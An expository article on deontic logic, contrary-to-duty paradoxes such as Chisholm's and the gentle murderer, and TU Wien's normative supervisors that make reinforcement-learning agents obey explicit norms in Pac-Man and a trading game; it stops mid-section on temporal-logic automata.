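# Deontic logic, contrary-to-duty obligations and normative supervisors for learning agents

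## Norms, reinforcement learning and the two test games

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, prohibition and permission. Both are relevant when an agent has to follow rules as well as earn reward. An agent that drives a car or handles hospital records acts among people who live under traffic law, privacy rules and ordinary manners, but pursuing reward does not by itself make the agent follow any of these. For example, a well-trained agent that is rewarded for saving time will run a red light if doing so is faster.

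Much of the work on this problem comes from TU Wien (the Vienna University of Technology), where Emery Neufeld, Agata Ciabattoni and their co-authors have built several systems since 2021 that make learning agents follow explicit norms. They have tested most of these systems in two small games, a version of Pac-Man and a trading game they designed.

### How a reinforcement-learning agent learns

The standard model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, such as the possible arrangements of pieces in a game; the actions available to the agent in each state; the probability that an action leads from one state to another; and a reward, a number the agent receives after each step. The next state depends only on the present state and the action. This is awkward for norms, because what an agent ought to do now may well depend on what it did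 earlier.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all future rewards, each discounted according to how far off it lies:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 points ten steps away counts for about 35 points now.

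Most of the Vienna systems use Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates a quantity Q(s, a): the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. The agent begins with arbitrary estimates and wanders about. Each time an action a takes it from state s to state s′ and earns a reward r, it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

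The maximum ranges over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a new target based on the step just taken, and the learning rate α sets the fraction of that difference by which the estimate changes. Suppose the old estimate was 20, the step earned 10, and the best action in the new state has an estimate of 30. With γ = 0.9 the new target is 37, and with α = 0.1 the estimate moves from 20 to 21.7. After enough steps the estimates settle, and the policy is to take the action with the highest Q. Researchers call the method model-free because the agent doesn't need a description of its environment. The agent can keep its estimates in a table if the environment is small, but in a larger one it has to approximate them, for instance as a weighted sum of features such as the distance to the nearest opponent.

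Applying a norm about red lights also requires knowing which states contain a red light. Researchers therefore use a labelled MDP, in which each state is labelled with the statements that are true in it. In a game, these labels are readily available. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, concede that assuming such labels would be a strong assumption in many real problems, and suggest that something like an object detector could supply them from images.

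### Kinds of norm

A norm is a rule about what an agent ought to do, must not do or may do, and the agent is able to break it. The set of norms an agent is subject to is its norm base. Norms that oblige, forbid or permit are called regulative. Most of them are conditional, and logicians write O(a|b) for "a is obligatory when b", where a and b here stand for statements. For example, given O(stop|red light), the agent has a plain duty to stop when the light is red. The agent violates the norm at any moment when b is true and a is not. The prohibition F(a|b) is the same as the obligation O(not-a|b). Some obligations also have a deadline, and the agent must either keep something true until then or make it true at least once before then.

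An act is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it, and strongly permitted if an explicit norm makes it an exception to a prohibition, as when the law lets an ambulance pass a red light. If a legislator later adds a prohibition that covers the act, a weak permission disappears, but a strong one can remain as an exception to the new rule. An agent cannot violate either kind of permission, because leaving a permission unused breaks no rule.

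Constitutive norms have the form "in context C, X counts as Y", and they connect the abstract terms in rules to the concrete things an agent does. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, gives the example of a prohibition on violating patient privacy. Opening file X does not by itself contradict that prohibition, which doesn't mention file X. It is a breach only when the prohibition is combined with a second norm, that opening file X counts as violating patient privacy. The philosopher John Searle called facts like the opening of a file brute and facts like a privacy violation institutional. A learning agent works almost entirely with brute facts, such as moving, picking something up or stopping, so a system that checks it against norms has to work out what those actions count as.

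### A norm and a safety constraint

Engineers have good methods for making learning agents obey safety constraints. They often write the constraints in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of states, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". In Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), Ciabattoni and Neufeld use a driving example to show why these methods do not carry over directly to norms.

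The rule that a driver should always keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind can be treated as a constraint or as a norm. As a constraint, it must hold throughout every acceptable drive, so a single tailgater makes the whole drive unacceptable, whatever the driver does later. A norm instead describes how a drive ought to go, and the rule still applies to the rest of the journey after the driver breaks it or another driver puts her in breach of it. A second rule then requires her to slow down and leave more space in front if the vehicle behind is closer than 10 metres. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which comes into force when an agent has violated another obligation, called the primary obligation, and so never applies on an ideal drive.

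An agent can also be safe without complying with norms. Ciabattoni and Neufeld imagine a self-driving car that avoids every collision but behaves so oddly or rudely that the people around it start to drive dangerously.

### Why designers do not just write the norms into the reward

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues raised three objections to the obvious remedy of adding points for good acts and subtracting points for bad ones. First, rewards and penalties do not guarantee the desired behaviour. Second, nobody can tell from the trained policy's learned numbers why one action complies with the norms and another does not. Third, the norms are part of the training, so even a small change in them means training the agent again from scratch.

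Designing the penalties is also laborious. Neufeld divides the task into deciding which actions in which states deserve a penalty and deciding how large each penalty should be. The first part is easy for a single speed limit, but for a whole traffic code, in which some rules modify or override others, the designer must work out by hand which actions violate the code in every situation the agent might meet. Learning the reward from human behaviour avoids this work, but there may not be enough demonstrations for a given task, and no one has proposed a way to verify that the people in them behaved well.

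These objections are not equally strong. The one about guarantees holds against penalties chosen by guesswork, but Manel Rodriguez-Soto and his co-authors have shown how to compute the smallest weight on an ethical reward that ensures the agent learns what they call an ethical policy. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), accept this and adopt much of the method. They still object that people write the ethical reward itself by hand and can get it wrong. Almost any method that works through the learning process requires retraining, and they acknowledge that their group's own earlier penalty system does too. The case for explicit norms therefore rests mostly on how much work it takes to specify good behaviour and on being able to see afterwards which rule an agent broke.

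### Pac-Man with forbidden ghosts

In the arcade game Pac-Man, the agent moves through a maze eating food pellets while two ghosts, one blue and one orange, wander at random. Touching a ghost normally ends the game. If Pac-Man eats one of the maze's two power pellets, the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and Pac-Man can eat them.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Eating a food pellet | +10 |
| Each time step | −1 |
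| Eating a scared ghost | +200 |
| Eating the last food pellet (game won) | +500 |
| Touching a ghost that is not scared (game lost) | −500 |

The idea of forbidding Pac-Man to eat the ghosts comes from *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018), which used the version of the game that the University of California, Berkeley, wrote for teaching. In that version, scared ghosts move at half speed for 40 frames, so they are easy to catch, and a player who wants the best score should hunt them. The ban therefore conflicts directly with the reward. The paper introduces it purely as a demonstration. Later authors have called the resulting behaviour ethical, and *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), a philosophical review, can only presume they mean just that Pac-Man leaves the ghosts alone. That reading seems right, because the game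 can test whether an agent follows a rule that lowers its score, but not whether the rule is a good one.

In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) reused the maze, which measures 20 by 11 cells and contains 97 food pellets, and named the ban on eating ghosts "vegan". The best possible score is 2170, or 1370 for a player who eats no ghosts. The 800-point difference comes from eating four ghosts, two for each power pellet. An agent trained on the score alone, with no norms in force, ate about 1.7 ghosts a game and averaged 1608 points.

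The agent's only actions are north, south, east, west and stop, so the norm base needs constitutive norms that specify when an action counts as eating a ghost. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost when a scared ghost is within reach of the cell to the north. Because the ghosts move at random, Neufeld and colleagues took a cautious approach and counted any move that could end in eating a ghost as eating one. Occasionally two scared ghosts close in on Pac-Man from both ends of a corridor, and every available action, including stopping, is then a violation.

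The "vegetarian" variant lets Pac-Man eat one of the two ghosts, the orange one in the 2022 experiments and the blue one in the 2026 experiments of Neufeld and colleagues. The two versions also differ in their logic. The earlier norm base drops the ban on eating orange ghosts, which leaves eating them weakly permitted. The later one keeps the ban on both and adds a strong permission for blue, so the agent has to treat one norm as an exception to another. The 2026 maze is also smaller, at 5 by 18 cells with 55 food pellets and a top score of 1795, so raw scores from the two sets of experiments are not comparable.

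### The Travelling Merchant

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni created the second game in 2022 in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A merchant crosses a forest, laid out as a grid, from its home to a market on the far side. On the way it can extract wood from trees and ore from rocks. In the first version, extracting a resource and picking it up are separate actions, while later versions have only extraction. The merchant earns reward for gathering resources and for each item it unloads at the market. Later versions add a penalty for unloading anywhere else. In most versions the merchant cannot turn back.

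Bandits attack the merchant when it enters a dangerous cell. It can end the attack by fighting or by negotiating, which means unloading its goods and handing them over. It can also try to flee, but in the published experiments this always fails and the attack continues. A merchant without norms takes the road with the most resources and fights its way through.

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) uses a miniature map to show how reward can conflict with a norm. The map has one rock, one tree and one dangerous cell; each extraction earns 50 points and each item delivered earns 100. Suppose a norm forbids extracting wood. A merchant that obeys takes only the ore and earns a return of 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰, or about 75 points with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. One that also fells the tree earns 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰, or about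 143. For obedience to yield the higher return, the penalty for felling the tree must exceed 50 + 100γ⁶, or about 103 points. If the market were ten steps further away, a penalty of about 69 would be enough. The right penalty therefore depends on the map and the discount factor as much as on the gravity of the offence, which is a large part of why hand-written penalties are so unreliable.

Pac-Man and the Merchant test different things. Pac-Man involves chance, and experimenters judge a system by counting its violations over hundreds or thousands of games. The Merchant's world is small and, as they have set it up, free of chance, so a reader can tell from the merchant's route whether it did the right thing. It is therefore well suited to illustrating a logical difficulty, but success there is weak evidence about larger or less predictable environments, especially because the group designed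 the game for its own systems.

The norm bases that researchers have written for these games repeatedly require agents to respect exceptions and to settle conflicts between norms. The vegetarian Pac-Man has to respect an exception, as does an "environmentally friendly" merchant that must not gather wood unless it is carrying none. Neufeld and colleagues create a conflict by obliging Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100 while the vegan ban remains in force. In the 2025 experiments, the merchant must reach the market by sundown and keep out of danger, but the only way out of its home area leads through a dangerous cell.

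The remaining requirement is to handle duties that arise when another duty is violated. A "pacifist" merchant must avoid dangerous cells, but if it is in one and under attack, it must give up its goods rather than fight. On the map that Neufeld uses, the merchant has to pass through the first dangerous area but can go around the second, so it should surrender its goods in the first and then take the poorer, safer road. The similar rule for Pac-Man is that if it does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. People can follow such instructions easily, but they have troubled logicians since Roderick Chisholm published a paradox about them in 1963.

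## Chisholm's paradox and the logic of duties that follow a violation

Modern deontic logic began with Georg Henrik von Wright's 1951 paper. A revised version of his system, standard deontic logic (SDL), became the benchmark for the field. In 1963, Chisholm showed that SDL cannot represent some ordinary instructions about what to do when someone violates a duty. Logicians have proposed many repairs and still disagree about which one is right.

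### Standard deontic logic

SDL adds a single operator, O, to propositional logic. For any statement p, Op means "it is obligatory that p". With ¬ for "not", O¬p means that p is forbidden, and ¬O¬p means that p is permitted. The other symbols are ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then". In propositional logic, p → q is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false. This causes much of the trouble described below.

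The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists two axioms and a rule that are specific to obligation:

- Axiom K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional is obligatory and its first part is obligatory, then so is its second part.
- Axiom D: Op → ¬O¬p. If something is obligatory, its opposite is not.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem of the logic, then so is Op.

Necessitation makes every logical truth obligatory. This sounds odd, and few logicians defend it as a claim about duty. They keep it mainly because it places SDL in a well-studied family of logics. Together with axiom K, necessitation yields an inheritance rule: if q follows logically from p, then Oq follows from Op.

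Logicians interpret O using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Relative to any given world, some worlds are ideal, and Op is true if p is true in all of them. Axiom D holds because SDL requires at least one ideal world, and p and ¬p cannot both be true there. The actual world need not be ideal, so Op can be true while p is false, which is how SDL represents a violation. SDL can't represent much more about a violation, because a world is either ideal or not, and O depends only on the ideal worlds, where nobody has violated anything.

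### Chisholm's four sentences

Chisholm's example concerns a man called Jones, whose neighbours need help. Jones ought to go and help them. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go.

The four sentences seem consistent with each other, and none seems to follow from the others. Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them". The most literal translation into SDL leads to a contradiction in four steps.

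| Line | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Og | Jones ought to go |
| 2 | O(g → t) | It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them |
| 3 | ¬g → O¬t | If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them |
| 4 | ¬g | He doesn't go |
| 5 | Og → Ot | Line 2 and axiom K |
| 6 | Ot | Lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | O¬t | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 8 | ¬O¬t | Line 6 and axiom D |

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other, and in classical logic anything at all follows from a contradiction.

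In the translation, O governs the whole conditional in line 2 but only the second half of the conditional in line 3. Giving both conditionals the same form removes the contradiction but creates another problem.

Suppose O stands outside both conditionals, so that line 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t). This follows from Og alone, because Jones goes in every ideal world, and any conditional beginning "if Jones doesn't go" is automatically true there. By the same reasoning, Og also implies O(¬g → t), and even that it ought to be that if Jones doesn't go, he burns down his neighbours' house. So O(¬g → ¬t) can't express the fallback duty, since Og implies a formula of this form whatever the fallback is.

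If the O instead stands inside the conditional in both lines, line 2 becomes g → Ot, which follows from ¬g because a conditional with a false first part is true. Jones would then make every statement about what he must do if he goes true just by staying at home. The only remaining combination, with the O inside in line 2 and outside in line 3, makes both conditionals redundant.

A formal system can avoid contradiction and redundancy but still produce implausible duties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives an example similar to Chisholm's, in which you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday. If you break the promise, you ought to apologise when you meet her on Saturday. Suppose you break it. Many formal systems then combine the duty to keep the promise and the duty to apologise into a single duty to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping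 it. Logicians call this the pragmatic oddity. Nobody would draw that conclusion from the story, so a good repair has to block it too.

### The gentle murderer

In 1984 James Forrester published a shorter paradox, in which Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to murder him gently. Let m stand for "Smith murders Jones" and n for "Smith murders Jones gently".

| Line | Formula | Source |
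|---|---|---|
| 1 | O¬m | Smith ought not to murder Jones |
| 2 | m → On | If he murders him, he ought to do so gently |
| 3 | m | He murders him |
| 4 | On | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | n → m | A gentle murder is a murder |
| 6 | Om | Lines 4 and 5, by the inheritance rule |
| 7 | ¬O¬m | Line 6 and axiom D |

Line 7 contradicts line 1. *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (Joaquin, 2023) presents a version in which Forrester starts with O(m → n) and derives line 2 using the principle that O(p → q) implies p → Oq. SDL does not contain that principle, but the paradox doesn't need it, since line 2 is a natural translation of the English sentence.

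Forrester's example needs only one prohibition and one fallback, whereas Chisholm's needs two conditional duties. It also rules out some easy answers. Jones's failure to go and his telling the neighbours are separate events that might happen at different times. But Smith's gentle murder is itself the act that violates the prohibition, so he cannot comply with the fallback without violating the primary duty at the same moment.

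Forrester himself suspected that the inheritance rule was at fault. The rule also leads to Ross's paradox, in which an obligation to post a letter implies an obligation to post it or burn it. But Prakken and Sergot object in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* that we need at least a restricted form of the rule, because someone who knows that he must not kill has to be able to infer that he must not kill by strangling.

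Joaquin's own solution follows the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda in applying O to imperatives such as "Stop!" rather than to statements of fact, so that a duty to murder gently no longer implies a duty to murder. His counterexample to the inheritance rule is weak because it uses the conditional "if Amanda's room is dirty, then Amanda cleans it", which is not a logical truth, and SDL's rule applies only to logical truths. Regulations about states of affairs, such as what may stand around a cottage, are also hard to fit into a theory designed for commands to act.

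### Factual and deontic detachment

Most logicians concluded that a conditional duty is neither an ordinary conditional with an O inside it nor an O in front of an ordinary conditional. They therefore made the conditional form O(q|p) a basic operator of the logic, called dyadic because it takes two statements. They then had to decide how to get from conditional duties to unconditional ones. There are two obvious rules:

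- Factual detachment: from p and O(q|p), infer Oq.
- Deontic detachment: from Op and O(q|p), infer Oq.

Factual and deontic detachment each look harmless, but a logic that keeps axiom D can't accept both without restriction. By factual detachment, if I ought to apologise given that I have broken a promise, and I have broken one, I ought to apologise. By deontic detachment, if I ought to visit my aunt, and ought to bring a present given that I visit her, I ought to bring a present. Applying both rules to Jones restores the original clash. He ought to go, and ought to tell his neighbours given that he goes, so by deontic detachment he ought to tell them. He does not go, and ought not to tell them given that he doesn't, so by factual detachment he ought not to tell them.

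In *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, Loewer and Belzer found that the solutions to Chisholm's paradox proposed by 1983 were divided between two kinds of conditional obligation, each of which captured only part of how we use "ought".

Defenders of factual detachment usually replace the arrow with a stronger conditional, like those Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed. In their theory, "if p, then q" is true if q is true in the worlds most like ours in which p is true. Jones's staying at home then no longer makes every conditional beginning "if Jones goes" true, and the four sentences are consistent and independent. But the clash returns if the duty to tell is written with its O outside the new conditional, as Chisholm's English suggests. The promise case still produces the pragmatic oddity, because the duty to keep the promise and the detached duty to apologise both hold.

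A further objection is that unrestricted factual detachment makes duties too easy to acquire. Suppose Smith is going to murder Jones tomorrow but could refrain. Under factual detachment, Smith has an unconditional duty today to murder Jones gently, simply because he is going to murder him.

Defenders of deontic detachment avoid this result, but they have to explain the purpose of a conditional duty if its condition can be met without any duty following. They usually answer with a restricted rule that allows us to infer Oq from O(q|p) only when p is settled, meaning that it can no longer be changed. Once the promise can no longer be kept, the duty to apologise becomes unconditional.

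### Ranking the worlds

The Swedish philosopher Bengt Hansson gave the dyadic operator a meaning in 1969. Instead of dividing worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones, he ranked them from better to worse. O(q|p) is true if q is true in all the best worlds in which p is true, and the unconditional Oq is true if q is true in the best worlds of all. Chisholm's story fits this ranking, with the best worlds first:

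1. Jones goes and tells his neighbours.
2. Jones goes without telling them.
3. Jones stays at home and says nothing.
4. Jones stays at home after telling them he is coming.

Jones goes to help his neighbours in the best worlds overall. In the best worlds where he goes, he tells them he is coming, and in the best worlds where he stays at home, he doesn't. All three duties remain true if he actually stays at home, so the four sentences are consistent. Reversing the ranking of the two kinds of world where he stays at home makes only the duty not to tell false, and reversing the ranking of the two where he goes makes only the duty to tell false, so neither duty follows from the other three sentences. The same approach handles gentle murder, since the best worlds contain no murder and the best worlds with a murder contain a gentle one.

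Deontic detachment holds in this system, but factual detachment does not. Even though Jones stays at home, he still has an unconditional duty to tell the neighbours he is coming, because he tells them in the best worlds. This sounds like bad advice, but the defence is that Jones can still go, and that intending to neglect one duty doesn't release him from the others that depend on it.

Prakken and Sergot defend Hansson's operator by reading O(q|p) as a duty relative to a context p that the speaker takes for granted. "Kill gently" is a duty within the context of killing, while the duty not to kill belongs to a wider context. Deciding to kill does not remove the wider duty, so both stand. The duty to kill gently holds without the context only if the killing is objectively settled, which is again the restricted form of factual detachment. This reading also helps answer a standard complaint about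 Hansson's logic, that it makes O(p|p) true for every possible p. On this reading, "Given that you murder, you ought to murder" means only that the best worlds containing a murder contain a murder, however monstrous it sounds.

Prakken and Sergot's main criticism is that Hansson's logic treats too many sets of rules as consistent. A code might have three rules without exceptions: nobody may kill, nobody may offer cigarettes, and anyone who kills must first offer the victim a cigarette. Hansson's semantics makes these rules consistent, because the best worlds contain neither killings nor offers of cigarettes, while the best worlds with a killing may still contain such an offer. Prakken and Sergot think that on one natural reading the code contradicts itself, because the ban on offering cigarettes was supposed to cover killers too. Hansson's semantics does not require the best worlds containing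 a violation to resemble the ideal worlds as closely as that violation allows.

That requirement turned out to be difficult to state precisely. The two authors admit that their own earlier system allowed inferences they did not want, and they conclude that the usual tools of possible-world semantics are not enough to state it. They sketch a solution that uses a non-monotonic logic, in which new information can cancel a previously justified conclusion. Hansson's ranking therefore explains how a duty and its fallback can be consistent, but not which other duties still apply after a violation.

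### Duties that change with time

Another family of repairs adds time to the logic. Logicians such as Job van Eck represent possible histories as a tree that branches towards the future. At any moment, the histories still open are those that share the actual past, and whatever holds in the best of them is obligatory at that moment. Branches close as time passes, so duties change.

This works well for the broken promise. Let k stand for "you help your friend on Friday" and a for "you apologise on Saturday". Write O₁ for what is obligatory as of Monday and O₂ for what is obligatory once Friday has passed. On Monday you can still keep the promise, so you ought to help (O₁k) and ought not to apologise (O₁¬a). If you don't help, every branch on which you helped is inaccessible by Friday night. It is then settled that the promise is broken, so the conditional duty to apologise detaches and O₂a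 is true. Axiom D rules out O₁a together with O₁¬a, but allows O₂a together with O₁¬a. The pragmatic oddity disappears too, because the duty to keep the promise no longer exists after Friday and so can't combine with the duty to apologise.

The temporal account handles Chisholm's own story less well. Jones presumably has to tell his neighbours he is coming before he sets out, when he can still go. On the temporal account, as on Hansson's, he is then obliged to announce a visit that he will not make.

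Prakken and Sergot noticed a further gap, although they had once thought temporal cases unproblematic. Suppose I ought to attend my neighbour's birthday party and, some time later, pay my taxes. I miss the party. The futures that used to be ideal are no longer possible, so the theory has to select a new set of best futures. I should still pay my taxes in all of them, but nothing in the definition guarantees that I do. This is the cigarette problem again, with the passage of time playing the role of the killing.

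The more serious difficulty is that duty and violation can coincide. Prakken and Sergot's best-known example comes from an imaginary set of regulations for holiday cottages:

- There must be no fence.
- If there is a fence, it must be a white fence.

A cottage owner with a fence breaches the first regulation for as long as the fence stands, and the second applies during exactly the same period, so the primary duty and the fallback cannot be separated in time. The owner can take the fence down tomorrow, but that does not alter her duties today. Distinguishing acts from circumstances, as some authors do, does not help either, because having a fence and having a white fence are both states of affairs.

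Attaching times to the two fence duties gives them the same time, and the result depends on whether the system treats present facts as settled. If it does, every accessible world contains a fence now, so "no fence" cannot be obligatory, even though the owner is violating that duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves that a related set of rules leads to a contradiction in many temporal systems. Those rules forbid a dog, forbid a warning sign if there is no dog, and require a sign if there is one. Van Eck's system treats only the past as settled. The two fence regulations are consistent there, but only because he also uses Hansson's ranking of worlds, which would make them consistent without any reference to time.

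The cottage regulations also show how a fallback differs from an exception. Suppose a third regulation allows a fence if the cottage is by the sea. An owner by the sea who puts up a fence violates nothing, whereas an inland owner who puts up a white fence complies with the rule about colour but still has to pay any fine for having a fence. A logic that lets the rule about white fences override the ban would treat the two owners alike. Defeasible deontic logic allows stronger rules to defeat weaker ones, so it must not count a violated norm as a defeated one.

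### Ideal and actual duties

José Carmo and Andrew Jones agree that context matters, but in the system they developed from the 1990s onwards, people's decisions determine the context. The system distinguishes between what is fixed by the decisions the people concerned have made and what would be fixed whatever they decided. Each kind of fixity has its own kind of unconditional duty. If q is obligatory given p, and p is fixed by the decisions people have made, then q is actually obligatory, provided that both q and ¬q are still possible. If p is fixed whatever anyone decides, then q is ideally obligatory, under a similar condition.

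If you have decided not to keep your promise, you have an ideal duty to keep it and not apologise, and an actual duty to apologise. Different operators represent these duties, so axiom D does not apply across them, and the logic cannot combine them into a duty to do both. Similarly, an owner who is determined to have a fence has an actual duty to make it white and an ideal duty to have none.

Carmo and Jones drew up nine requirements for a solution, including consistency, independence, coverage of timeless cases, a way to express that a violation has occurred, and freedom from the pragmatic oddity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their system meets all nine but faces a strong objection. Duties ought to guide action, and the ideal and actual duties in the promise case call for incompatible actions. If only the actual duty guides action, you can get rid of the duty to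 keep your promise just by resolving to break it. But as long as you can still change your mind, it seems you ought to. Prakken and Sergot raise much the same worry when they insist that a ban on fences still applies to an agent who is determined to have one.

Kjos-Hanssen (2020), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, showed that one of the conditions on Carmo and Jones's models conflicts with the others, and proposed a way to remove the conflict. Carmo and Jones published a revised logic in 2022. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) finds a paradox that persists in their approach, in which getting a C becomes obligatory if a C is somewhat desirable and the best grade, an A, is unavailable. This defect is weaker than a contradiction but serious in a theory of second-best conduct, because settling for an acceptable outcome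 is different from being obliged to bring it about.

### Input/output logic

All of these systems treat norms as statements that are true or false in worlds. Makinson and van der Torre (2003), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, instead treat a norm as an ordered pair (p, q), which requires q when p holds and has no truth value. A set of such norms takes facts as input and produces duties as output. The input facts do not automatically become duties, so the logic has no built-in counterpart to O(p|p).

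With f for "there is a fence" and w for "there is a white fence", the cottage norms are (⊤, ¬f) and (f, w), where ⊤ stands for a condition that is always met. If the input is f, both norms apply, and the raw output contains ¬f as well as w. These are inconsistent with each other, and ¬f is also inconsistent with the input. *Constraints for Input/Output Logics*, which the two authors published in 2001, therefore adds a filter. The procedure has three steps:

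1. List the subsets of the norms whose output is consistent with the input.
2. Keep the largest of these, meaning those to which no further norm can be added without causing a conflict.
3. Read off the duties that they produce.

For the input f, only the subset containing (f, w) remains, and the duty is to have a white fence. Without f in the input, both norms remain and the duty is to have no fence. In Jones's case the norms are (⊤, g), (g, t) and (¬g, ¬t). Given the input ¬g, the procedure sets aside the duty to go, (⊤, g), and keeps the other two norms. Of these, (g, t) is not triggered, so his only duty is not to tell.

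The method is simple and general, and it gives useful advice to somebody who can no longer avoid the violation, but its filtered output omits the violated duty. A judge who wants to know whether the cottage owner owes a fine has to compare the unfiltered output with the facts, where ¬f clashes with f. The method also treats everything in the input as settled. An owner who could still pull down her fence learns only what colour it should be, unless somebody leaves the fence out of the input and applies the method again.

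### When norms conflict

Parent and van der Torre (2015) explain in *Constrained I/O logics* that the filter was also meant to handle dilemmas, in which two duties conflict although nobody has done anything wrong. In 1930 the philosopher W. D. Ross held that duties like keeping promises and helping one's parents each give a reason to act, and that we have to weigh them when they conflict. Suppose you have promised to visit a friend for tea, but your mother falls ill and needs you to do her shopping. If you can't do both, your promise gives you a reason to go to tea and your duty to your mother gives you a reason not to.

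This is impossible in SDL because Op and O¬p together contradict axiom D. Both p and ¬p would have to be true in every ideal world, so there could be no ideal world, but SDL requires at least one.

The obvious remedy is to give up axiom D, but this is not enough. Axiom K and necessitation still allow the following derivation, in which r is any statement whatever:

| Line | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
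| 1 | Op | First duty |
| 2 | O¬p | Opposed duty |
| 3 | O(p → (¬p → r)) | Necessitation, since the formula inside is a logical truth |
| 4 | O(¬p → r) | Lines 1 and 3, by axiom K |
| 5 | Or | Lines 2 and 4, by axiom K |

If you ought to go to tea and also ought not to, it follows that you ought to do everything, including both robbing a bank and not robbing one. Logicians call this deontic explosion. The possible-worlds picture gives the same result, because if there are no ideal worlds, every statement is trivially true in all of them. Dropping axiom D, which rules out conflicting obligations, therefore does not resolve Chisholm's paradox. It would oblige Jones to do everything and wrongly treat his situation as a dilemma.

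To tolerate conflict, a logic must weaken the principles that derive new duties from existing ones. One option is to give up conjunction, the step from Op and Oq to O(p ∧ q). This prevents two opposed duties from yielding a duty to do the impossible, but it also blocks some good inferences. For example, if you ought to phone or write to somebody, and ought not to phone, then surely you ought to write, but deriving this normally requires combining the two duties. Another option is to give up inheritance, the principle that creates the difficulty about killing and strangling.

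van der Torre and Tan keep both principles but fix the order in which they apply. Explosion can begin with weakening. From "you ought to phone" one infers "you ought to phone or rob a bank", and by combining this with "you ought not to phone" one gets a duty to rob a bank. Their system has two phases. Duties may combine in the first phase, provided they are jointly possible, and only in the second may one infer weaker duties from the results. The good inference about writing survives, because it combines first and weakens afterwards. The bad one would have to weaken first, and the system blocks it. The price is that the order of steps in an argument now matters, as it does not in ordinary logic.

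Input/output logic obtains a similar effect by choosing among norms. Given the norms (⊤, p) and (⊤, ¬p), the filter finds two largest consistent subsets, with one norm in each. A cautious approach accepts only the duties that both subsets yield, so it gives no duty either way about p. A bolder approach follows one subset, but the norms need an order of priority to determine which one.

Prakken, by contrast, keeps axiom D because he thinks a rational system of norms should not contain conflicts. He places SDL inside a non-monotonic logic that can reason from conflicting norms without deriving every statement. Conclusions come from weighing arguments, and a stronger duty can defeat a weaker one. He and Sergot keep contrary-to-duty obligations out of this weighing. If your mother's illness outweighs your promise to come to tea, you have a good excuse for missing it. Smith has no such excuse,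 because his duty to murder gently is never weighed against his duty not to murder, and a gentle murderer still deserves the full penalty for murder.

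## Why a single temporal-logic formula cannot carry a duty and its fallback

Adding time to deontic logic did not solve the case in which a duty and its fallback apply at the same moment. Engineers still have reason to write norms in a temporal logic, because there are well-tested methods for training an agent to satisfy a temporal formula. These methods work for many norms but fail when one duty arises from the violation of another.

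### Formulas about runs

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes runs. A run is a sequence of states, each labelled with the statements that are true in it. LTL adds several operators to propositional logic:

- ○p: p is true at the next moment.
- ◇p: p is true at some moment, now or later.
- □p: p is true now and at every later moment.
- p U q ("p until q"): q is true now or later, and p is true at every moment before that.
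- p R q ("p releases q"): q stays true up to and including the moment when p first becomes true, or for ever if p never does.

Here is a short run of the Travelling Merchant:

| Moment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | home | tree | danger, attack | rock | market |

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at moment 0. This run satisfies ○tree and ◇danger but not □¬danger. It also satisfies ¬market U danger, because the merchant meets danger before reaching the market.

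LTL describes runs that never end. LTLf is the version for finite runs, which suits games and other tasks that finish. The operators are the same, but some formulas have different meanings. In LTL, □◇market means that the merchant is at the market infinitely often, whereas in LTLf it means only that the merchant is there at the last moment. The Vienna group used LTL in 2022 and has used LTLf since 2024, but the difficulty with fallback duties is the same in both.

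### Training an agent to satisfy a formula

To train an agent on a formula, engineers first translate the formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads the labels of each moment in turn. The automaton for □¬danger needs only two states. It starts in "intact", moves to "broken" when it first reads the label "danger", and stays there.

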